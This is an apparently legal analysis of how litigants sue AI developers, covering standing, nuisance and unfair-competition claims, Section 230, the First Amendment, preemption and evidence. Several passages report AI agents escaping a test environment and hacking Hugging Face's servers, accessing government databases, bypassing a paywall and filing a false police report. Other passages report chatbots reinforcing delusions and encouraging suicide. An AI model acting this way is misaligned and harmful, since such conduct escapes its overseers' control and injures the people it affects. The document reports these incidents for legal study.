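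Chat logs make these cases easier to prove than most suicide cases, because they can show how a person's state changed from week to week. The easiest case to prove is that of someone who had been coping, used the chatbot heavily, and got worse as it discouraged them from talking to anyone else. A short period of use, earlier suicide attempts, or logs in which the chatbot repeatedly gave crisis-line numbers would help the company. A living plaintiff can testify, but the company can also examine the plaintiff and their medical history. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Matthew Platkin sued OpenAI and Microsoft in March 2026 for a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman who blames ChatGPT for severe psychiatric injury.

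*Somebody else committed the violence.* The law does not generally require anyone to control another person's behaviour, and a third party's crime usually breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. The victims' families therefore need to show what the company knew. Edelson's cases vary widely in what they allege it knew, and the account that follows is only the plaintiffs' side.

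The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT endorsed her son's paranoid delusions and placed her at the centre of an imagined conspiracy before he killed her and himself. Edelson describes the case as depending on the chatbot's behaviour, not on any warning to the company's staff. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families allege that OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's account months earlier, that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm, and that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI banned the account without telling the police, and the shooter opened another. The company can argue that the police might not have prevented the attack even if OpenAI had called them.

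A woman suing as Jane Doe has stronger evidence that OpenAI was warned. Her former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to stalk her. OpenAI's systems flagged him and shut down his account, but a human reviewer restored it. She reported him to the company by name, and it promised to act but never followed up. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI is not a therapist, and courts have been reluctant to extend the duty far, but her case is closer to *Tarasoff* than a random shooting victim's because she identified both herself and her stalker.

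If liability depends on what a developer knew about flagged accounts, it can reduce its exposure by flagging fewer of them. This is a version of the problem Ramakrishnan raised about safety testing. Suits over what the chatbot said don't create this incentive. They work best if the chatbot did more than supply facts, because OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University cases is that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information.

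Few people can sue over a near miss. In a case against Google, a man's family alleges that the Gemini chatbot drew him into delusions and sent him, armed with knives, to a place near Miami International Airport. The family can sue over what happened to him, but the travellers who might have died there cannot, for the same reason that Hunt could not.

### Four nonprofits ask for a freeze

On November 12, 2026, the Public Citizen coalition tried to avoid that difficulty by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. Its other members are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists a lawyer from LASST among the coalition's counsel.

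According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits ask for two orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable system on the day of filing. The other would bar them from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

All of this rests on a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs label five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

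- using AI systems to build better versions of themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement;
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that the developer may be unable to control.

No statute forbids the first two by name, so the plaintiffs rely on broader law, mainly public nuisance. They also appeal to California's policies of promoting the safe development of frontier AI and protecting computers from unauthorised access, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). To hold the companies responsible for what their agents did, they cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

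The complaint also quotes the defendants' own warnings. Anthropic, for example, told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Some of the quotations are weaker, such as Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Hunt had also used that remark, and conceded that it was probably a joke.

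#### Why state court, and why this statute

Article III does not bind state courts, so the nonprofits do not have to show an injury that is certainly impending. California's Unfair Competition Law sets its own test for who can sue. Almost anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public until 2004, when voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to plaintiffs who have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice.

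An organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding, for instance by advising doctors, and the California Supreme Court held that this time could count as lost money or property. The court required that the organisation have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, that the practice threaten that mission, and that the resources not be spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it.

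The federal rule is now much less generous. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), which the Hawaii judge relied on against Hunt, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes. The nonprofits' case would probably have failed on that ground in federal court. But the companies can't easily use the federal rule against the nonprofits, because if they moved the case to federal court and showed that the nonprofits lacked standing there, the judge would have to send it back to state court instead of dismissing it.

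A private person can sue directly for a public nuisance in California only if it did them special harm, different in kind from the harm to everyone else. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff who relies on nuisance has to meet the "money or property" test instead. A judge can also issue an injunction against someone who merely "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. In its statement in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the coalition reads this law as allowing a freeze now, without waiting for mass casualties.

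#### How strong the nonprofits' standing is

Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* reports that all four plaintiffs say they have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten. The plaintiffs need a separate link to each defendant, since a group that spent money in response to OpenAI's agents has not necessarily lost anything because of Meta.

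The doctors in *Aetna* were responding to a policy already in force. The nonprofits are responding partly to past incidents and partly to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the companies will probably argue that spending in response to the catastrophe was voluntary. Among the plaintiffs, Public Citizen and Heat Initiative can point to work on other subjects that they put aside. The Alliance for Secure AI, as its name suggests, exists to work on AI, so the companies can argue that it has been doing its ordinary job.

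Suing five developers answers part of the objection that defeated Hunt, since an order would cover most of the leading American companies. It would not cover foreign developers, though, and a judge asked to freeze an industry will want to know what the freeze would achieve. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of control problems but a much harder case for the injunction. In Hetzscholdt's view, they tend to treat incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them, whereas regulators manage the risks of aircraft and drugs, which are also imperfectly understood. But the comparison also helps the plaintiffs, because aircraft and drug makers need official approval before they sell anything, and no equivalent approval exists for frontier models.

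The order would also be hard to enforce. The judge would need a way to decide whether a new model is "more capable" than an old one when it is better at mathematics and worse at writing. Compliance would be far easier to check with the order LASST itself requested, which would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers.

The day after filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. The companies will probably first file a demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, and lack of standing is an obvious ground for it. On November 16, California's attorney general filed his own nuisance case against OpenAI in the same court.

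### Agent incidents and present losses

The nonprofits describe many victims of AI agents, but none is a plaintiff. The best known is Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026 after escaping a test environment. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21 and called it a "warning shot" in August. Hugging Face published its own findings, and independent researchers examined parts of the incident.

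The incident caused an actual loss that a plaintiff could sue over. Until then, a plaintiff worried about loss of control had to rely on statements like Hunt's about what "could" or "may" happen. A company whose servers an AI agent has entered can list what it spent on investigating the breach, repairing its systems and reassuring its customers. It can name the developer responsible, in this instance because the developer admitted it, and a court can order the developer to pay. Federal and California anti-hacking laws both let the owner of a computer sue for losses of this kind.

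Those laws were written with human hackers in mind, and they require the intruder to have acted intentionally or knowingly. OpenAI did not mean to break into Hugging Face. California's law on autonomous AI removes one defense, but it does not clearly establish intent. Negligence is a safer claim for a hacked company, since it requires only that the developer was careless in containing its agents. But courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so damage to data or equipment would strengthen the claim.

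Other incidents have produced other potential plaintiffs. The coalition's complaint refers to agents that gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gave the Philadelphia police a false report, and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The last two involved Anthropic's models, so OpenAI is not the only possible defendant. A health agency that has to investigate a breach has substantial costs, while a state whose paywall an agent avoided may have lost little more than a fee.

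Victims are not always willing to sue. A technology company may prefer to settle privately with a developer it does business with, and a public body may not want to reveal its weak security. LASST and California have both sued over the Hugging Face attack, though neither owned the servers. LASST had to use the diversion argument, with its uncertainties, to get into court, but Hugging Face would not have needed it.

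A victim that wants an injunction also has to show that it is likely to be harmed again. A service that AI developers and their agents use constantly can plausibly fear another intrusion. A library that an agent once tried to enter has less reason to. Developers will point to their new safeguards, as OpenAI did when California sued it. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said it had strengthened its protections and published detailed reports since the attack. OpenAI also complained that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, which is close to the argument it used successfully against Hunt.

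### Why attorneys general need no injury of their own

That argument is much less useful against a state. An attorney general enforcing a consumer-protection law can sue over the violation itself, without asking the court to repair a loss, because the legislature has forbidden the conduct and told a public official to stop it. In *People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General relied on the power to sue in the name of the people of California to stop unfair competition and collect mandatory penalties for every act. Proposition 64 tightened the rules for private plaintiffs but left this power in place. County prosecutors have it too. In a case over magazine subscriptions, the California Attorney General sued alongside district attorneys from San Francisco, Los Angeles and other counties.

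Public nuisance has always been mainly a claim for governments to bring, because the injury is to the public. Only private plaintiffs have to show special harm. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 each filed in their own state's court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*), so none of them has to meet the federal test for standing.

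In California's complaint against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company's actions could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. A federal judge dismissed Hunt's case over the word "could", but Bonta can use it because the state does not need to be the one at risk. He still has to prove that OpenAI's testing is an unreasonable interference with public safety, or that its statements about safety were deceptive, and a judge may find a general danger too vague to prove either.

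An advocate who has strong evidence but no injured client may do better to take the evidence to an attorney general than to search for a plaintiff. The advocate then gives up control of the case, because the state decides what to ask for and when to settle. If a judge rules that the nonprofits suing in the same courthouse as California lack standing, the state's case continues. If a judge accepts the state's argument that uncontrolled AI agents are a public nuisance, the nonprofits can rely on that reasoning in their own suit, provided that it has not been dismissed.

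## Checking for immunities and other legal bars in the United States

A plaintiff with standing can still lose if the developer's lawyers find a legal rule that ends the case before a court decides whether the developer did wrong. The lawyers usually start by contesting the choice of court. In the motion to dismiss, they raise immunity, free speech and federal law. They leave until later any arguments that depend on facts, such as whether the plaintiff sued in time.

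In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) studied how AI disputes fare in federal court. They found 727 opinions that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages and kept the 559 in which it mattered to the dispute, dating from 2006 to April 2026. In 217 of those, AI was only a tool in the lawsuit, typically a chatbot that had drafted someone's court papers. Of the other 342, 135 concerned intellectual property, 86 concerned consumer protection, and only 38 concerned harm covered by tort law. Only 44 of the 342 involved generative AI.

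The study concludes that threshold issues such as standing and arbitration often ended claims before a judge considered the harm. It does not count how often this happened, so a litigator cannot use it to estimate the odds. It also leaves out state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending. Its comparison of the opinions with a public database of AI incidents is more informative. About a quarter of the incidents (261) were safety problems and failures of AI systems, which had no clear counterpart among the opinions. One reason the study gives is that negligence law generally requires an injury that has already happened, so near misses rarely reach a judge.

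### Arbitration and forum clauses

Most people who use a chatbot have accepted terms of service that may send disputes to arbitration or to courts in a place that suits the company. Arbitration may be tolerable for someone who wants compensation, but it defeats most strategic aims because the hearing is private, the arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, and the terms often forbid class actions.

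These clauses generally bind only the people who accepted them, so they do not bind a state or shooting victims who never had a ChatGPT account. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not stop a federal agency from suing over the same conduct. A minor can usually cancel a contract. When parents sue over their own loss, California courts generally do not hold them to an agreement their child made, although a claim that belonged to the child may still have to go to arbitration. Under *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), a company's terms cannot take away a Californian customer's right to seek an order that protects the public.

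In September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The users claimed that Microsoft had made OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The judge also dismissed their antitrust claim, so they gained little from the arbitration ruling.

A company can sue a user who ignores its forum clause, which fixes where users must sue. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued Elon Musk's company xAI in New York, alleging that its chatbot Grok had generated sexually explicit images of her. xAI then sued her in Texas for breaking its terms by suing elsewhere, and on October 20, 2026, a Texas federal judge refused to dismiss the company's suit (Clough 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). Three weeks earlier, a California federal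 judge had refused to pause a proposed class action over similar images or move it to Texas (Konnath 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Because the two rulings favored different sides, the safest plaintiff in a deepfake case is someone who never had an account and so never agreed to the company's terms.

A developer can also ask a court to defer to another court where a similar case is pending. In April 2026, OpenAI argued that a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother Suzanne Adams, was too similar to a case already pending in state court. The federal judge, Richard Seeborg, doubted that the state case would resolve the dispute, and he let the suit go ahead, according to Courthouse News. Two judges may now rule on much the same facts, so each side has two chances at a favorable ruling, and OpenAI could use one as precedent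 in other cases.

Executives who live in another state may argue that the court has no power over them, as the founders of Character.AI did in Garcia's case. Garcia conceded that the usual rules did not reach them and argued instead that the company was their alter ego, which requires proof that they dominated it and misused the corporate form. The founders remained defendants, but nobody had yet proved anything against them, so the Center for Humane Technology goes too far in crediting the judge with piercing the corporate veil. Adding executives may increase pressure on a company, but it also lets the defence file another motion.

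### Section 230

Under Section 230, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. A company loses this protection if it was responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's developer therefore depends on who created the chatbot's words.

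The plaintiffs argue that the developer's own system produced the content. No other person wrote the messages that Adam Raine received from ChatGPT. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect AI output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* makes the defence's counterargument by relying on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a recommendation algorithm as a passive channel indifferent to content. The comparison is weak because *Taamneh* was about whether Twitter had aided terrorism, not about Section 230, and because Twitter's algorithm passed on posts written by users, whereas a chatbot writes its own text. But a data-privacy lawyer told Fortune (2025) that courts tend to extend Section 230 as far as they can. Senator Josh Hawley anticipated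 this with a bill clarifying that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it.

On March 24, 2026, Judge Seeborg reached different results in two suits over fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text, and the judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta. He gave the example of a scammer who asks for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns and receives one that begins "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The scammer did not write that line, so it was Meta's, as the National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* explains. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and the judge dismissed the case under Section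 230.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs then lost because of the argument that had got them past Section 230. If Meta helped to write the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's own false statements to people buying shares, and a 1998 federal statute bars most state-law class actions of that kind. Seeborg dismissed the case in June, and another judge followed him in two similar cases in July. The law professor Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), calls this a familiar pattern in the western federal courts, in which plaintiffs get past Section 230 and then hit another obstacle. The securities statute will not affect a suit over a suicide, but a litigator should test each way of framing a claim against every bar, not just the one it was meant to avoid.

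Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that claims about safety features, system design and duty of care have sometimes gone ahead where claims treating the company as a publisher would fail. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeal court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed and, they said, encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. In June 2026, a California judge upheld the verdict against Meta and YouTube over social media addiction. She had repeatedly told the jury not to base liability on activities protected by Section 230, and found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects an appeal court to overturn the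 ruling.

Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least at the motion to dismiss, when a judge has to accept the plaintiff's account of how the system works. Section 230 would be a stronger defence if evidence later showed that a chatbot had copied the harmful passage from a website or repeated what the user typed. A suit over an agent that breaks into a server should not raise the issue, because the plaintiff is not complaining about anything the developer published.

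### The First Amendment and *Garcia*

A developer that cannot argue that its model's output is someone else's speech may argue that the output is protected speech. The First Amendment restricts only the government, but damages count as government action because a court orders them. Judges have used this reasoning for decades to reject suits that blamed films, songs and games for suicides and violence.

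*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was the first major test for chatbots. According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023 and was addicted within months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, which told him they loved him and exchanged sexual messages with him. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and told one character that he could "come home" to her. The character encouraged him, and he died by suicide that day.

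In their First Amendment defence, Character.AI and Google relied mainly on users' right to receive speech and said little about any right of their own to speak. Goldman suggests in an earlier blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that they did this to avoid saying who published the chatbot's words, which could hurt them in a defamation case. A company that claims the words as its own speech also makes it harder to argue later that Section 230 applies because the words came from somebody else.

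On May 21, 2025, Judge Conway ruled that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center at MTSU reports. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, or why chatbots resemble the video games that the Supreme Court has protected. She did not hold that chatbot output lacks protection, so the companies could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

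Goldman criticizes this reasoning, arguing that words strung together are obviously speech and that the only real question is who is speaking. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory in a piece titled *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman also points to an Illinois ruling, *Angelilli v. Activision*, that rejected claims about addiction to the game platform Roblox partly on First Amendment grounds. Another judge could easily accept that a chatbot's sentences are speech, and the plaintiff would then have to show why the law may punish that speech. A complaint should therefore not depend on Conway's answer.

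Suing over design also helps against a First Amendment defense. In the social media case, the California judge held that the Supreme Court's protection of platforms' editorial choices did not settle whether the First Amendment bars liability for harmful design features. Goldman argues, however, that design is itself expression and that a court could not constitutionally order an app to check its users' ages. His second argument has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify age. That ruling concerned sexual material that the state may keep from children, so it does not automatically justify age checks on a general chatbot.

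Another way is to sue over speech that the First Amendment protects less, such as defamation. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative commentator Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit against Google over its AI's false statements that he had been accused of rape and convicted of crimes. Google did not argue that the statements were true. Starbuck's complaint relied partly on a statement by the AI that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google argued that a system he called unreliable could not be trusted on this point. The judge replied that she could not assume at this stage that the system's statements were always false (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026). She also declined to consider Google's accuracy warnings yet.

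Plaintiffs can easily survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, because the alleged facts need only support a conceivable claim. Federal courts require a plausible one. Summary judgment is harder to survive. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after discovery showed that a reasonable reader in the circumstances would not have believed the chatbot's false statement.

A plaintiff can also sue over what the company did rather than what the chatbot wrote. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, a widow argues that free speech cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. This theory is easier to sustain against a company that restored a dangerous user's account than against one whose chatbot only answered questions. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI again asked the judge to dismiss the plaintiffs'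 complaints, which they had amended, arguing that established law does not recognise the claims, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

*Garcia* will not resolve these questions. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause. The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Defendants in federal court usually cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, so no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The Center for Humane Technology had hoped for precedents, but the case produced only a trial judge's preliminary ruling.

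### Whether a chatbot is a product

The companies' other main argument in *Garcia* was that the app was not a product. Conway treated it as one for claims arising from defects in the app, such as the failure to verify users' ages and the lack of a way to report problems, but not for claims arising from the "ideas or expressions within" it. On this approach, a complaint should identify features that the company could have changed without censoring a particular message.

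Goldman argues that the distinction is illusory because nobody can explain what is wrong with a chatbot without discussing what it says. He would limit product liability to physical goods. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that holding developers liable regardless of fault would discourage them from releasing systems that do more good than harm. Neither objection would protect a developer from an ordinary negligence claim.

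Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had manufactured a component of the app. The complaint alleged that Google employees had built the first version of the underlying model and that Google had later supplied computing services and technology. Goldman warns that any company that licenses a model for another company's chatbot might be liable on this reasoning. Litigators could use it to sue a frontier developer over harm that occurred in a smaller company's app, but the allegations against Google were unusually strong. Google had refused on safety grounds to release a chatbot by Character.AI's founders in 2021, and in 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired them.

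The courts in the two main groups of ChatGPT cases have not yet ruled on OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product. In the coordinated California cases, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforces delusions and endorses suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed settling the question with the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

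Until a court or Congress decides, plaintiffs should plead negligence as well, so that losing the product argument need not end the case. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that it had no duty to protect users from other people's fraud. Seeborg let the negligence claim go forward at first because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had done more than "sit idle". A plaintiff who alleges that the chatbot made things worse is therefore in a better position than one who alleges that the developer failed to rescue someone.

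### Preemption by federal law

Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law if Congress says so, if a company cannot obey both, or if Congress has left the states no room to regulate. Nearly all the claims against developers rest on state law, and a preemption ruling can end every state-law claim at once. But Congress has not passed a general AI statute that could have this effect.

President Trump has tried to discourage state AI regulation without an act of Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and this one is aimed at laws written for AI, such as California's safety statute, not at the much older law of negligence and nuisance. A claim under general law is therefore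 safer from federal attack than one that depends on a new AI statute.

#### What the Hawaii climate case suggests

The Justice Department has already tried to stop states from suing an industry that the administration supports. In April 2025, Hawaii announced that it would sue oil companies over climate change. Two days later the federal government asked a court to forbid the suit, and Hawaii filed its case the next day. In *United States v. State of Hawaii* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently dismissed the government's case for lack of standing.

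A federal judge dismissed the government's attempt to block Hawaii's climate change lawsuit because its theory was too speculative. She would have had to predict which claims Hawaii would bring, that the state would win, that the companies would change their behaviour, and that this would damage national energy policy. She added that federal and state courts do not normally restrain each other's proceedings. The government had also misdescribed the case, since Hawaii was suing over deceptive marketing and not trying to regulate emissions, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit*. The Justice Department sued Minnesota in May 2026 even though a federal court had dismissed a similar suit against Michigan.

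By the same reasoning, the federal government would struggle to stop California's suit against OpenAI just by arguing that it interferes with national AI policy. The judge noted, however, that the government had not challenged a Hawaii statute, so a direct challenge to a state AI statute would be a different case. Companies can also raise preemption as a defence without having to establish standing, and Maryland's Supreme Court recently held that federal law preempted the climate claims there. A suit that accuses a developer of lying about safety is less vulnerable to preemption than one that asks a state judge to limit AI development nationwide.

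#### What Congress might do

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Goldman noted at the time that the final wording would determine whether the moratorium affected suits like Garcia's. A law that preempts state "regulation" of AI may still allow ordinary tort claims, especially if it expressly preserves them.

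Other bills address liability directly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI tools, if the developers publish information about their models. The bill would not cover a teenager talking to a chatbot at home. Hawley's proposals would expand liability instead.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, according to The Next Web, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." Congress has passed neither bill. Before committing to a long case, a litigator should check whether the preemption clause of whichever bill is advancing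 spares common-law claims and pending suits. Filing early may not protect a case, since Congress ordered courts to dismiss pending suits when it gave gun manufacturers immunity in 2005.

### Laws that only an attorney general can enforce

A private plaintiff can't always sue a developer for breaking a law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also gives injured people no right to sue.

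California plaintiffs may be able to use SB 53 indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a claim of "unlawful" practices on a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law. Developers will argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general. The plaintiffs can reply that the legislature reserved only the penalty for the attorney general. They would still have to show that they lost money or property because of the violation.

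New York has no equivalent law against unlawful practices in general. Plaintiffs there would do better to argue that a developer deceived consumers about its safety procedures, using the documents the RAISE Act requires it to publish. Employees have more protection in California, where SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

### Political questions

Federal courts refuse to decide disputes that the Constitution assigns to Congress or the president, or for which there is no workable legal standard. In 2009 a federal judge in California used this political question doctrine to dismiss a suit by the Alaskan village of Kivalina, which blamed energy companies' greenhouse gas emissions for the erosion of its coast. The judge thought elected officials should decide what level of emissions was acceptable and who should pay. An appeals court in New York rejected the same argument that year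 in a suit by several states against power companies, reasoning that judges had long decided pollution cases under ordinary tort law.

The request for a freeze on all more capable models is the most exposed to this objection. The Public Citizen coalition filed in state court, where the federal doctrine does not apply, but California judges can similarly decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would require them to work out complex economic policy. The coalition will have to persuade a judge that stopping five companies would not require this. California's own suit against OpenAI is less vulnerable to the extent that it concerns whether one company tested its agents with reasonable care, since courts apply that standard every day.

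### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly to blame. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

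In August 2026, the federal appeal court for the western states reached a similar result under the federal anti-hacking law. It held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing", according to Techdirt. It is harder to decide whether that person is the developer that trained the model, the business that ran it or the customer who gave it a task. OpenAI was all three in the attack on Hugging Face, which makes that incident a better test case than one in which a separate customer gave the agent its task.

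Judges elsewhere may be unsympathetic to this defence even without such a statute. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that it did not know the advertisements were fraudulent because software had reviewed them. Judge Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks Seeborg gave too little attention to the question of when a machine's knowledge counts as its owner's.

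### Time limits

Every claim has a filing deadline, and a defendant that fails to get a late claim dismissed at the start can raise the deadline again at trial. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused the company and Sam Altman of abandoning its mission as a nonprofit and sought Altman's removal, among other changes. In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, AP reports. Musk said he would appeal.

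The jury's finding decided the case without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The trial would still have been useful to someone seeking disclosure, because emails, text messages and diary entries became public and two former board members testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness. But few nonprofits could afford such a trial, and a plaintiff who wanted a precedent on the duties of AI companies would have spent the money without getting one.

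In California, a plaintiff usually has one year to sue for defamation, two for personal injury or death, and four under the Unfair Competition Law. This period often starts only when the plaintiff discovers the harm or should have discovered it, and for a child it generally does not run until age 18. These extensions do little for organisations that monitor AI companies, because a defendant can use the newsletter or press release in which they first complained to show when they knew of the harm. If settlement talks drag on, the plaintiff can ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while they negotiate.

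Delay matters less to an attorney general suing over a continuing public nuisance, since under California law the passage of time can't make one legal. A company that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026 has a firmer deadline, because the federal anti-hacking law requires it to sue within two years of the attack or of discovering the damage.

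## Checking whether the evidence can be obtained

A claim can be legally sound and still fail for lack of proof. Before filing, a litigator has to work out which facts they must already have and which a court can later order the company to disclose.

### What a complaint needs

In federal court, a complaint must allege facts that make the claim plausible to survive a motion to dismiss and reach discovery. The judge ignores bare conclusions, such as a statement that OpenAI was careless. Plaintiffs may allege facts they can't yet prove if they say so and have good reason to expect that discovery will confirm them.

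In practice, plaintiffs need to know at the outset what harm they suffered, that the developer's model was involved, and at least one specific thing the developer did or failed to do. Discovery can supply the rest, including what staff knew, why managers approved a release, and which safer designs they rejected.

Federal courts require more detail in fraud claims than in most others. The plaintiff must set out who said what, when, and why it was false, and courts often apply the same rule to consumer-protection claims about deception. Someone who suspects that a developer's safety policy is misleading must therefore find a specific promise and a clear breach of it before filing.

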